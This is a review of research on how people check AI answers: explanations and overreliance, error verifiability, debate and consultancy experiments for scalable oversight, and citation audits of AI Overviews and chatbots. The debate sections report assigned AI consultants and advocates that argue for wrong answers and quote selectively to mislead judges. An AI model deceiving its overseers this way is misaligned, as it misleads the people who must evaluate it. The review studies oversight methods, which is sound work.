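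The 54% for the paragraphs is also low. For 18.5% of the claims, the ten paragraphs lacked some necessary evidence, and the model's explanations were accurate on 67.6% of those claims, against 80.4% of the rest. Missing evidence was therefore more common among the claims the model got wrong, and a reader with complete evidence might have done better than 54% on them.

At these rates, explanations lead to more correct judgements than paragraphs if the model is right more than about 70% of the time. Current models would probably be right much more often than GPT-3.5 was, so explanations would probably give higher overall accuracy. People would not necessarily catch more of the remaining errors, though, and a newer model's mistakes may be harder to see.

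Self-contradictions accounted for 41% of the cases where people overruled a wrong explanation. One claim, written as a rhyme, was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. The model called the claim false, but explained that he died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York City. One participant remarked that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. People can check for contradictions without the source text, but this won't catch a wrong explanation that is consistent with itself.

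### Explanations for both sides, and explanations with passages

Si and colleagues tested two ways to reduce overreliance. One was to show participants model-generated explanations for and against the claim, side by side. This raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when the ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the ordinary explanation was right, because participants no longer had a single verdict to follow and the explanation for the wrong side could be convincing.

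One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre's 2,326 wins ranked third in major league history. The supporting explanation also ranked him third, while the refuting one correctly ranked him fifth. Both referred to evidence from Wikipedia, so a reader who saw only the explanations could not tell which had reported it correctly. The right passage would have shown that he ranked fifth.

Participants most often chose the side that seemed more convincing. In about 27% of cases, they relied on agreement between the two sides, which occurred because the model sometimes failed to argue its assigned position. Later experiments tested debate, which also uses opposing arguments, with judges who could see only part of a passage.

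The other remedy was to show the explanation together with the ten paragraphs. People took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than with the paragraphs alone. They were more accurate when the explanation was right (87% against 79%) but less accurate when it was wrong (43% against 54%), even though they could see the source. Si and colleagues conclude that combining the two offers no benefit over the paragraphs. That may be too strong, since the gain from right explanations narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07) and a study with groups of 16 could easily have missed a moderate effect. Overall accuracy for the combination works out to about 77%, slightly above that of any other group.

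People may read the source less closely once they have an explanation. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence*, 208 participants could open two passages for each claim. They used the passages less often when they also had a written explanation, but turned to them when the explanation seemed flawed or incomplete. Even so, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that 64% of the participants opened both passages for every claim and only three opened none.

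The task affects how much people use an explanation. In a pilot for *Show me the evidence*, volunteers deciding whether each claim was true often concentrated on the passages and ignored the AI system's verdict and explanation. The researchers therefore changed the question to whether to use the system's prediction or do more research, and set a five-minute limit per claim. People who only want to know whether something is true, and have time to find out, may pay less attention to explanations than most experiments suggest.

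### Evidence without the verdict

The explanations in the CSIRO study contained a verdict, an argument and selected facts, any of which could have caused the overreliance. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated these components in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Their participants, who could all search the web, judged whether sentences from the chatbot Gemini were accurate.

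To help them, the researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check each sentence in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for evidence about each claim.
3. Select quotations from the results. A program confirmed that these matched the sources word for word.
4. Explain whether the evidence supports each claim.
5. Give a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

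Jain and colleagues ran this process 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They measured the system's confidence as the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict. Over all 1,918 sentences, the system was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for unaided people. But on the 280 sentences where the system's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The main comparison used these difficult sentences.

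Ten groups, with an average of 72 people each, saw different parts of the system's output. The table shows the share of correct judgements for three of the groups. The 45% is an estimate based on the other published figures.

| Help | All difficult sentences | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
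| The same plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

Only the search results with selected quotations significantly raised people's overall accuracy. They helped when the system was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped people more when the system was right but misled them when it was wrong, and these effects largely cancelled out.

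When the system was wrong, participants who saw its verdict with its confidence score, its reasoning or both did significantly worse than the unaided group. Showing the verdict alone, or the reasoning without a verdict, produced smaller drops that were not significant. Showing search results without selected quotations, or two opposing arguments, neither helped nor harmed participants. The system therefore seems to have been useful mainly for selecting quotations.

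There are two reasons for caution about the main result. First, Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with no help, and even if none had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one would look as good as the quotations did (p = 0.023). Second, the result applies to sentences that were difficult for the system. Where the system was more confident, some other kinds of help did better than quotations.

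The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of participants, the unaided group's accuracy on the difficult sentences rose from 67.3% to 74.1%, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. The full output, with its reasoning, verdicts and confidence score, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. A trial with newcomers may therefore overstate how much a tool will help people who check answers every day, or fail to show that it will hinder them.

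Jain and colleagues offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they judged at least 80% of the sentences correctly. The bonus did not significantly raise overall accuracy, and people who saw the system's reasoning and verdicts still followed the system when it was wrong.

In this experiment, unlike the others, every kind of help made people slower. The unaided participants did not have to read a long document and could stop searching when they liked, while the aided participants also had to read the system's output.

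The researchers also tried dividing the work, using the system's verdict when it was confident and a majority vote of people when it was not. Over all sentences, this was 89.3% accurate with unaided people and 91.3% accurate with people who saw the quotations, compared with 87.7% for the system alone. Some of the two-point difference between the groups may come from experience, since people from the earlier rounds could take part again in the run with quotations. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy.

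### A score for whether explanations expose errors

These experiments measured an explanation's value by how it changed people's judgements of right and wrong answers. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, turned this into a score called error verifiability. A rater first judges whether an answer is right without seeing an explanation, then the same rater or another judges it with the explanation. The responses fall into four groups, based on whether the answer was right and whether the judgement without the explanation was correct. The score is the mean of the four groups' accuracies with the explanation.

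Suppose the results are as follows:

| The answer is | Judgement without the explanation | Accuracy with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Incorrect (accepted) | 0.40 |
| Wrong | Correct (rejected) | 0.70 |
| Right | Incorrect (rejected) | 0.80 |
| Right | Correct (accepted) | 0.95 |

The score is (0.40 + 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.71. The separate figures are more informative. The explanation helped the rater catch 40% of the errors that had gone unnoticed, but it also led the rater to miss 30% of those they would have caught without it.

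A rater who accepts every answer has accuracies of 0, 0, 1 and 1 and scores 0.5, however often the model is right. If the same rater judges each answer with and without the explanation, and the explanation never changes the judgement, the accuracies are 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the score is again 0.5. Raters therefore don't score higher by agreeing with a model that is usually right, or when answers are easy to judge without help.

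Zhu and colleagues mostly used language models as raters, so they compared the models' judgements with people's on 40 competition mathematics problems. Nineteen students, who had passed a test of mathematics and reading, each judged eight answers with an explanation and eight without. They were right 80.9% of the time with explanations and 83.6% without. With only about 140 judgements of each kind, that difference could easily be chance. When the model raters had the explanations, they agreed moderately well with the students (kappa 0.50).

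They then scored seven models on five sets of questions, two in mathematics and three testing general knowledge. The more accurate models tended to get lower scores, mainly because the raters missed more of their errors. Raters also caught fewer of the hardest-to-spot errors on school mathematics problems after one small model, Tulu 3.1, went through direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the preferred response in each pair. The share they caught fell from 72% to 60%.

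Zhu and colleagues suggest that this kind of training makes wrong answers sound more convincing. Another explanation is that better models fail on harder questions, where errors are harder for anyone to see. Sorting the answers by how they were judged without an explanation controls for some of this difference in difficulty, but only roughly. The raters were also small models from 2025, which may have done poorly on questions that stronger models got wrong.

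Adding new information to the explanations reliably raised the score, but rewriting them in a clearer or simpler style did not. For the general-knowledge questions, the researchers had a stronger model check each statement in an explanation and mark the doubtful ones, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. None of these tests used passages, so raters could check statements of fact only from memory, though they could check the mathematics by working through it. The results therefore don't show whether a more accurate model's answers would be harder to check when raters have the source text.

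### Interactive layouts

Layout may matter more to people than it did to the model raters. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had 125 students check solutions to school mathematics problems. The students saw plain text or one of three interactive layouts: text that appeared one step at a time, a program-like list, or a diagram of linked steps. They judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly with plain text and 80.6% to 85.6% with the interactive layouts. They were also slightly faster with the interactive layouts, but no two individual layouts differed significantly in time.

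Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than any of the groups. The rate at which students located the faulty step is more convincing, because rejecting everything would not have raised it. It was 66.1% with plain text and 85.2% with the diagram. But each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the layouts also made people reject good ones. As in the error-verifiability tests, there was no passage to check.

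### Where explanations help

The case for explanations is strongest when readers have all the necessary text but lack the skill or background to use it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Everyone saw ChatGPT's answers, which were right on six of the ten questions. One group of 20 also saw ChatGPT's explanations, and another saw explanations written by an expert.

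| What participants saw | Questions answered correctly | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answer | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| The answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| The answer and ChatGPT's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

ChatGPT's explanations helped people follow its right answers and correct its wrong ones, and participants who read them scored higher than ChatGPT (60%). They still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. A correction counted only if the participant chose the right option instead of just rejecting ChatGPT's, so the correction rates can't be compared directly with the error-detection rates in the other experiments.

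The benefit did not extend to visual puzzles, which Cohen and colleagues tested with older models. On these puzzles, people who saw a written explanation corrected 16.2% of the wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups were not significant. In a separate experiment with similar puzzles, participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the AI. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Seeing the explanation or heatmap left it at 48.8% but made them more confident. The results may differ because people can check a verbal argument against the wording of a logic question line by line, whereas a description of a visual pattern is harder to test.

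With factual questions, an explanation can supply a fact that the passage leaves out. In the ExpertQA example about raising the pH of water, a reader who doesn't know that calcium carbonate is an alkali couldn't use the passage to check the claim. A true sentence of explanation would solve this, but the same reader would struggle to notice if the sentence was false. Some of Si and colleagues' participants wrote that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. Stating the missing fact separately, with its own source, would at least give such readers something to check.

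Explanations also save time, but the CSIRO figures suggest that checkers who use them accept more wrong answers. Suppose someone has to check 100 answers, 30 of them wrong. If the average times hold for every judgement, using explanations instead of the three paragraphs would save about 13 minutes. At the estimated acceptance rates, the checker would wrongly reject one right answer instead of 11, but would accept 18 wrong answers instead of six.

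## Experiments in which the judge sees only part of the passage

A novel or a 300-page report takes hours to read, compared with a few minutes for ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, so someone checking an answer about it usually has to rely on quotations. Whoever chose those quotations has read far more of the text than the checker has. Researchers have studied this situation by giving judges only a few minutes with a long story, or by hiding the story and letting advocates quote from it.

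### QuALITY's long stories

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a dataset that Pang and colleagues released in 2021. It contains multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. To find questions that people can't answer by skimming, they gave five people 45 seconds each with the text. The questions that most of the five got wrong make up the hard subset. Readers without a time limit answered 89% of that subset correctly.

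Judges choose between two of the four original options, the right answer and a tempting wrong one, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. They can rarely answer from general knowledge because the stories are fiction.

In one story, an alien ship has trapped a group of people, and the question is what the ship's main concern is. The right answer is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one replaces the masters with bounty hunters.

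### What a verified quotation guarantees

An advocate who has read the story could invent a line. To prevent this, the experiments from 2023 onwards used software that checks quotations against the text. In one version, the software marks a quotation as verified only if it matches the story exactly, and judges are told to trust only verified quotations.

A match proves that the quoted words are in the story, but the advocate can still misrepresent what they mean or leave out a line that points the other way. In the alien-ship example, the writers for both answers quoted the ship's remark that its masters "will be displeased" if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer for the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The ship also says that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you", which makes bounty hunters much less likely, but a judge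 without the story sees that line only if someone quotes it. The best argument against the wrong answer is that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which no quotation can show.

### Debate and consultancy

In a debate, two advocates argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one.

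In a consultancy, the judge hears from only one advocate, the consultant. Experimenters usually assign the consultant's answer at random, so it is wrong half the time. The judge can ask questions, but nobody presents the other side, so the risk of overreliance is the same as with the one-sided explanations in the previous section.

### Written arguments in 2022

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for assigned answers. Each argument was limited to 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

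The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had the whole story on screen for 90 seconds. Depending on the condition, they saw only the story, the story with the excerpts for both answers, or the story with the excerpts and the arguments. Clicking an excerpt took them to its place in the story. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and excerpts. Adding the arguments didn't help. In a later survey, a quarter of the workers reported mistrusting the arguments, though they were as accurate as the others.

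The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in them. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a counter-argument to each argument. They also chose better judges, keeping the top 16 of 32 freelancers from a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. Judges could abstain, and under one payment scheme they could expect to earn more by doing so if they were less than 60% sure. Under the other scheme, the threshold was 75%. The table shows the judges' decisions after they read the counter-arguments, or at the same stage if there were none.

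| Abstaining pays below | What judges saw | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | Story and excerpts | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| 60% sure | The same plus arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| 75% sure | Story and excerpts | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| 75% sure | The same plus arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

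Arguments made no significant difference to accuracy under either scheme. Weak writing probably doesn't explain this, since reviewers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and rated those for the right answers higher.

### Live debates in 2023

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge except for the parts the debaters quoted. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team. In each round, the two debaters together could quote up to 500 characters, or about 1.8% of an average story. The judge could question the debaters, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to end the debate.

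Judges competed on a leaderboard for the best average score:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. The score rewards judges for admitting doubt. A judge who declares 50% at the start and stops scores −1. A judge who asks for two more rounds scores −0.25 after giving the right answer 90%, but below −4 after giving it 5%.

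| Advocates | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

With human advocates, debate was significantly more accurate than consultancy (p = 0.04). It also averaged 2.7 rounds rather than 4.0, and the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story. Judges averaged a score of −1.24 after a human consultancy, so they would have done better by declaring 50% confidence and ending the session immediately. They were right about three quarters of the time, but their confident mistakes lowered their average score more than their correct answers raised it.

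The significance test treats every session as independent, although the same 19 people took part repeatedly, so the p-value overstates the strength of the evidence. The consultancies also started about four months after the debates, when the judges had more practice, which should have favoured consultancy.

Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues reviewed the mistakes and found that in 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater overlooked useful evidence.

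GPT-4 misled judges much less often as a consultant. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one, perhaps because its false arguments were easy to catch. It was also a poor debater, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

### Debates between models in 2024

A year later, models argued well enough for debate to help. For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. The advocates were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, the system generated 16 arguments and used the one a model rated most persuasive. Judges saw three rounds of argument with marked quotations, but not the story.

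Judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. In a separate test, judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. The 88% is close to the 89% that Pang and colleagues reported for people who could read the whole story, but Khan and colleagues chose questions on which such readers would probably do better than that.

The judges' confidence helped predict whether they were right. When judges read debates as finished transcripts, excluding decisions made with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and they answered 94% of those correctly.

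Selective quotation caused most of the consultancy errors. In 74% of them, the judge failed to obtain key evidence from a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. These consultants often quoted lines that seemed to support their answer and avoided lines that would refute it, though every quotation could be genuine. In debates, the most common problem was that the advocate for the right answer chose poor quotations, which happened in 67% of the errors.

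### Model judges, and consultants who are usually right

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used language models instead of humans as judges and tested them on nine tasks, including three in which the judge could not see the article. On those three, all but the weakest judge did better with debate than with consultancy or with no help, but every judge did best when it could read the article. This last result is weak evidence about people, because a model can read a long article in seconds and does not get tired. The reason to give people quotations is to save them the time and effort of reading the whole article.

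Kenton and colleagues also question the usual comparison with a consultant who is wrong half of the time, because such a consultant is easy to beat and most real systems are right more often. When the researchers let the consultant choose its own answer, it chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden article. Consultancy then gave higher overall accuracy than debate, but judges noticed wrong answers more often in debates.

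The human results from 2023 suggest the same trade-off. Judges were right in 60% of the consultancies where the consultant was wrong. If half of the consultants were wrong, the overall figure of 74% implies that judges were right in about 88% of the rest. At those rates, consultancy matches debate's 84% once the consultant is right about 86% of the time. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right:

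| | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 108 | 40 | 148 |
| Debate | 144 | 16 | 160 |

Debate produces slightly more errors but lets through fewer than half as many wrong answers. This calculation, like the earlier one for highlights, assumes that people don't become more trusting when errors are rarer.

### Judges who already favour an answer

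QuALITY judges start with almost no opinion about which answer is right. In Michael and colleagues' study, their initial confidence in each answer was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. People checking a real answer often already believe something about the topic or expect the system to be right, so they may favour information that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias).

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Confirmation bias*, using questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it was in fact right 75% of the time. In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with a chatbot, and half the people first read arguments for both answers. Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, but the arguments did not significantly affect how much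 people improved. When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments did better, but this result came from an exploratory analysis.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and researched each one online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4. Both groups were right about 74% of the time. After the research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong.

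Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but misleading search results could have had the same effect. Only ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer, too few to settle the question. Those ten averaged 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 people who had seen the answer. Neither experiment hid a passage, but someone who sees an answer before the quotations is in a similar position and may count every quotation that fits as confirmation.

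*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges with stronger opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judge factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o argued both sides in debates and one side in consultancies, citing sources. Judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates and 60.0% after consultancies. In consultancies, judges who started with a wrong answer kept it 81% of the time when the consultant defended it, and judges who started with a right answer gave it up 51% of the time when the consultant attacked it. These last two figures are hard to compare because they come from different claims, and the claims people initially got wrong may have been harder.

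Debate may help even when judges can't check any source. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on claims about unfamiliar technologies, such as whether supersonic passenger aircraft ever existed. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and judges had no text to check quotations against. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but barely changed with consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages fit groups of about 92 and 80 people, which are small enough that the nine-point difference between the final figures could easily be due to chance.

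### Why the results differ

The experiments with QuALITY stories seem to contradict each other, but they compared debate with different things.

| Experiment | Human judges | Access to the story | What debate had to beat | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 194 | All of it, for 90 seconds | Excerpts for both answers | No improvement |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 16 | All of it, for 5 minutes | Excerpts for both answers | No significant change |
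| Michael and colleagues, human advocates | 19 | Quotations only | One advocate | +10 points |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 | Quotations only | One advocate | +10 points |

The 2022 studies tested whether arguments help people who already have excerpts chosen by both sides. The later studies tested whether a second advocate helps people who would otherwise hear only one. Both findings can be true if debate helps mainly because one side quotes the lines the other left out.

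A test with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge fits this explanation. Khan and colleagues found that the model was most accurate when the debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Their human judges didn't take this test, but in a survey of 16 of them, 81% reported relying mostly on the quotations.

Live exchange probably explains little of the gap. Michael and colleagues suggested that debate worked in their experiment partly because judges could ask questions and debaters always had to expect another reply. But Khan and colleagues' judges were equally accurate whether they questioned the debaters or read a finished transcript. Kenton and colleagues cut debates between models from three rounds to one and found no significant effect on model judges, though nobody has tested the number of rounds separately with human judges.

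Judges who can search the story themselves have less need for someone to argue for an answer, and when they have only 90 seconds, reading arguments takes time they could spend on the story. But the arguments also failed to help judges who had five minutes.

The crowd workers in 2022 earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a right answer, which strongly encouraged accuracy but also speed. The 2023 judges received hourly pay and competed for a ranking, and the 2024 judges had five weeks of practice rounds before the main test. More committed judges may get more out of a long argument. No experiment varied pay or training while keeping the rest of the debate fixed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

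In the second 2022 study, arguments seemed slightly harmful when judges had little reason to abstain, and the difference disappeared when abstaining earned a larger reward. The change was only a few points and could be due to chance, so it can't explain a ten-point gain in the later studies. Judges in the later studies had to choose an answer, but they could express doubt through their stated confidence.

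More skilled advocates make judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. With human advocates instead of GPT-4, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancies. Khan and colleagues saw the same pattern with model judges as debaters and consultants became more persuasive. A trial with unskilled advocates may therefore show no benefit from debate because unskilled consultants mislead few judges.

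### Is the knowledge gap artificial?

Kenton and colleagues object that these experiments limit the judge "artificially", because the judge could understand the story if allowed to read it. A person supervising an advanced AI system might instead be unable to follow its mathematics or reasoning, and quotations would not help with that. On tasks without a hidden article, their model judges did little or no better with debate than when answering alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) similarly notes that experiments on debate often study judges who lack decisive evidence, and it studies problems where nothing is hidden.

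Michael and colleagues reply that hiding the text is a fair way to model a situation in which advocates know much more than the judge. The text, like a large scientific literature, is far too long to fit into the debate, so the advocates have to select evidence from it. Hiding a work of fiction also lets researchers create a knowledge gap on questions whose answers they already know. Michael and colleagues accept that this is only one kind of gap, and that their results may not carry over to differences in reasoning or persuasive ability.

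Missing text is the right problem to study for checking answers against long documents, because the checker could understand the document but doesn't have time to read it. However, it is unrealistic that the judge can never open the document. Someone checking a contract can usually click on a quotation and read the surrounding page, as the 2022 judges could, and can also search for text the advocates haven't quoted. In the alien-ship example, searching the story for "bounty" would show within seconds whether it mentions bounty hunters, but judges who see only quotations have to take an advocate's word for it.

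## Citation checking in deployed search and chat systems

Unlike the participants in these experiments, someone who asks a search engine or chatbot a question can read the answer without opening the few links that come with it. The links protect that person from a mistake only if they open the sources and the sources bear on whether the answer is right. Browsing records show how often people open the sources. To find out what the sources contain, researchers and journalists ask the products questions and compare the answers with the cited pages.

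### Clicks on the sources of AI Overviews

Since 2024 Google has placed a generated summary with links, called an AI Overview, above many of its search results. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, followed 900 US adults from a panel recruited by postal address to be as representative as possible. The panelists let Pew Research Center record their browsing from 1 to 31 March 2025, including 91,121 visits to Google search pages. On 10 and 11 April the researchers retrieved the same search pages and found an overview for about 18% of searches. They then classified each visit by what the person did next.

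| Next action | Pages with an overview | Pages without |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | Not applicable |
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Google tends to show overviews for longer searches and for questions, and people might click less after such searches anyway. Chapekis and colleagues therefore fitted a model that controlled for the length of the search, whether it began with a question word, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and how often each person usually clicked. People were still less likely to click when an overview appeared. The published coefficients imply that an overview roughly halves the odds of a click after a one-word search and lowers them by about 29% after a five-word question with a noun and a verb.

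The study is observational, and its controls can't account for how much someone wanted to know. But *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a randomised field experiment in which overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%. The overviews therefore probably caused much of the gap between 15% and 8%.

The 1% figure is approximate. Chapekis and colleagues saw the search pages at least ten days after the panelists did, and Google doesn't always respond to a search in the same way. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) cites a study that found a 33% inconsistency rate in whether an overview appears. The Pew researchers also counted only the first three cited links, and a phone may show none until the user taps "Show more". But they counted a click whenever the next page matched one of those three links, even if the person had reached it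 through the ordinary results. These errors would have to be very large to hide a common habit of opening sources.

### Checking without clicking

The fact that a user didn't click a citation doesn't prove that they skipped a check they needed to make. Someone who already believes that the femur is the longest bone has nothing to look up, and someone asking about a film out of idle curiosity may not need to be certain.

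People can also catch an error without leaving the results page. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes a man in Toronto who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The overview stated that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, but a newspaper headline directly below it mentioned the mystery surrounding his death. Other people run a second search and compare the answers, which the Pew study would record as continuing to search.

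A click doesn't prove that someone checked the answer either, since people also open links to read more or to buy something. The 1% is best read as a rough upper limit on how often people do one kind of check, comparing the overview with the full page it cites. It doesn't show whether the few people who clicked did so on the answers that most needed checking.

### Hovering and clicking in chat systems

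In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) watched 12 undergraduates use nine chat systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The students were given set questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, and told to study each answer and evaluate its accuracy. The instructions did not mention references. Hover and click rates for references stayed below 25% on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5.

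Ouyang and Narechania see a possible "trust gap", and the low rates are more striking because the students were supposed to be judging accuracy. But the students had no personal stake in the questions and may have known some of the answers. High satisfaction is also reasonable when an answer is right. With only 12 students from one setting, the study can't give a reliable rate for any of the nine systems, and cursor data don't show whether someone read the name of a website beside a sentence.

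In a larger experiment, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online in March 2024 and had each ask a chatbot based on GPT-4 ten questions of their choice. About two thirds of the participants received citations, shown as numbers that revealed a web address when hovered over. These participants looked at an address for only 9.8% of the 1,976 answers with citations, although 42% of them did so at least once.

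Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, a comment piece in the trade magazine Press Gazette, reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. This survey figure is a self-reported share of users, whereas the Pew figure is a share of visits taken from browsing records. A quarter of users could click occasionally even if the links in nearly every answer go unopened.

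### Citation recall and citation precision

Two measures assess how well citations support an answer. Citation recall is the share of the answer's statements that its citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of its citations that support the statement they are attached to.

Suppose an answer makes four statements. The first has two citations, and both support it. The second has one, which also supports it. The third has two citations, neither of which supports it, and the fourth has none. Recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. If the system dropped the third statement's citations, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 50%. When recall is low, readers will often find no support for the statement they want to check, and when precision is low, many of the links they open won't support it.

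Sielinski credits both measures to Liu and colleagues, whose 2023 audit of generative search engines found that these systems often cited sources that didn't support their claims. The results describe those products as they were in 2023, but later audits also check whether citations support the claims.

SourceCheckup, an evaluation of medical answers, shows why the unit of counting matters. Eswaran, Golev and colleagues (2026), in *CryptoAnalystBench*, summarise it as finding that 50% to 90% of citations were not fully supported by their sources. Xu and colleagues give what appears to be the same range as a share of statements. The first would measure precision and the second recall. A share of whole answers would differ from both, since one unsupported statement is enough to fail an answer. If each of ten statements independently had a 90% chance of being supported, only about 35% of answers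 would be fully supported.

### Three audits of AI Overviews in 2026

Three audits from 2026 tested the same product and reached very different results.

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an audit that Oumi ran for the New York Times. The audit used SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions from OpenAI, and Oumi's own model for detecting unsupported claims. Xu and colleagues collected 55,393 trending US searches between 13 March and 21 April, which produced 7,583 AI overviews. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared them with the cited pages. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) asked Google 3,611 health questions between 16 and 18 September, and 3,481 returned an overview.

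| Audit | Questions | Text used for the comparison | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | 1,609 from SimpleQA | The fragments that Google's links point to | 67% of claims |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Full text of all the cited pages | 89% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | Full text of the pages cited for the statement | 47% of cited statements |

Part of the gap arises because the audits checked claims against different text. Many of Google's links lead to a particular fragment of a page. Oumi compared claims only with those fragments, so it would mark a claim unsupported even if the next paragraph supported it. Xu and colleagues accepted support from anywhere on any cited page, and the typical overview cited eight pages. Oumi's method is closer to what a hurried reader would see after following a link, since finding all the support that Xu and colleagues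 counted could and would take more patience.

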